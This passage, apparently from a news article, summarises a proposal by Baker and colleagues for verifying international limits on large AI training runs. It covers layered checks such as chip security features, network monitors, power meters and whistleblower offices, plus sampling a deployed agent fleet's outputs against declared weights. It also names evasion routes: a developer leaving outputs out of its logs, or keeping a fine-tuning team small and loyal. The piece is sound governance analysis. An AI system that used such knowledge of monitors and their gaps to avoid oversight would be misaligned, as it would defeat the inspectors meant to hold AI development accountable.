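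Baker and colleagues don't claim to cover work on that scale. Their proposal is for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It combines six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed each layer to verify compliance on its own, so that one failure would not defeat the whole scheme. However, many of the technologies don't yet exist or haven't been seriously tested.

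Their proposal may be more useful against a secret research agent after its training, because a developer needs far more computing power to run a fleet of agents than to fine-tune one. They suggest requiring a declared training history for any model a developer uses on a large scale. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the fleet's work with the declared weights. If undeclared weights had produced 1% of the outputs, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those outputs. The network devices would need to supply the sample, since the developer could omit incriminating outputs from its own logs.

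This evidence would come only when the agent was already working, but people inside the company could know sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors in private, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, but a fine-tuning stage might involve only a few. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether whistleblowing would work if a developer kept such a group small and loyal.
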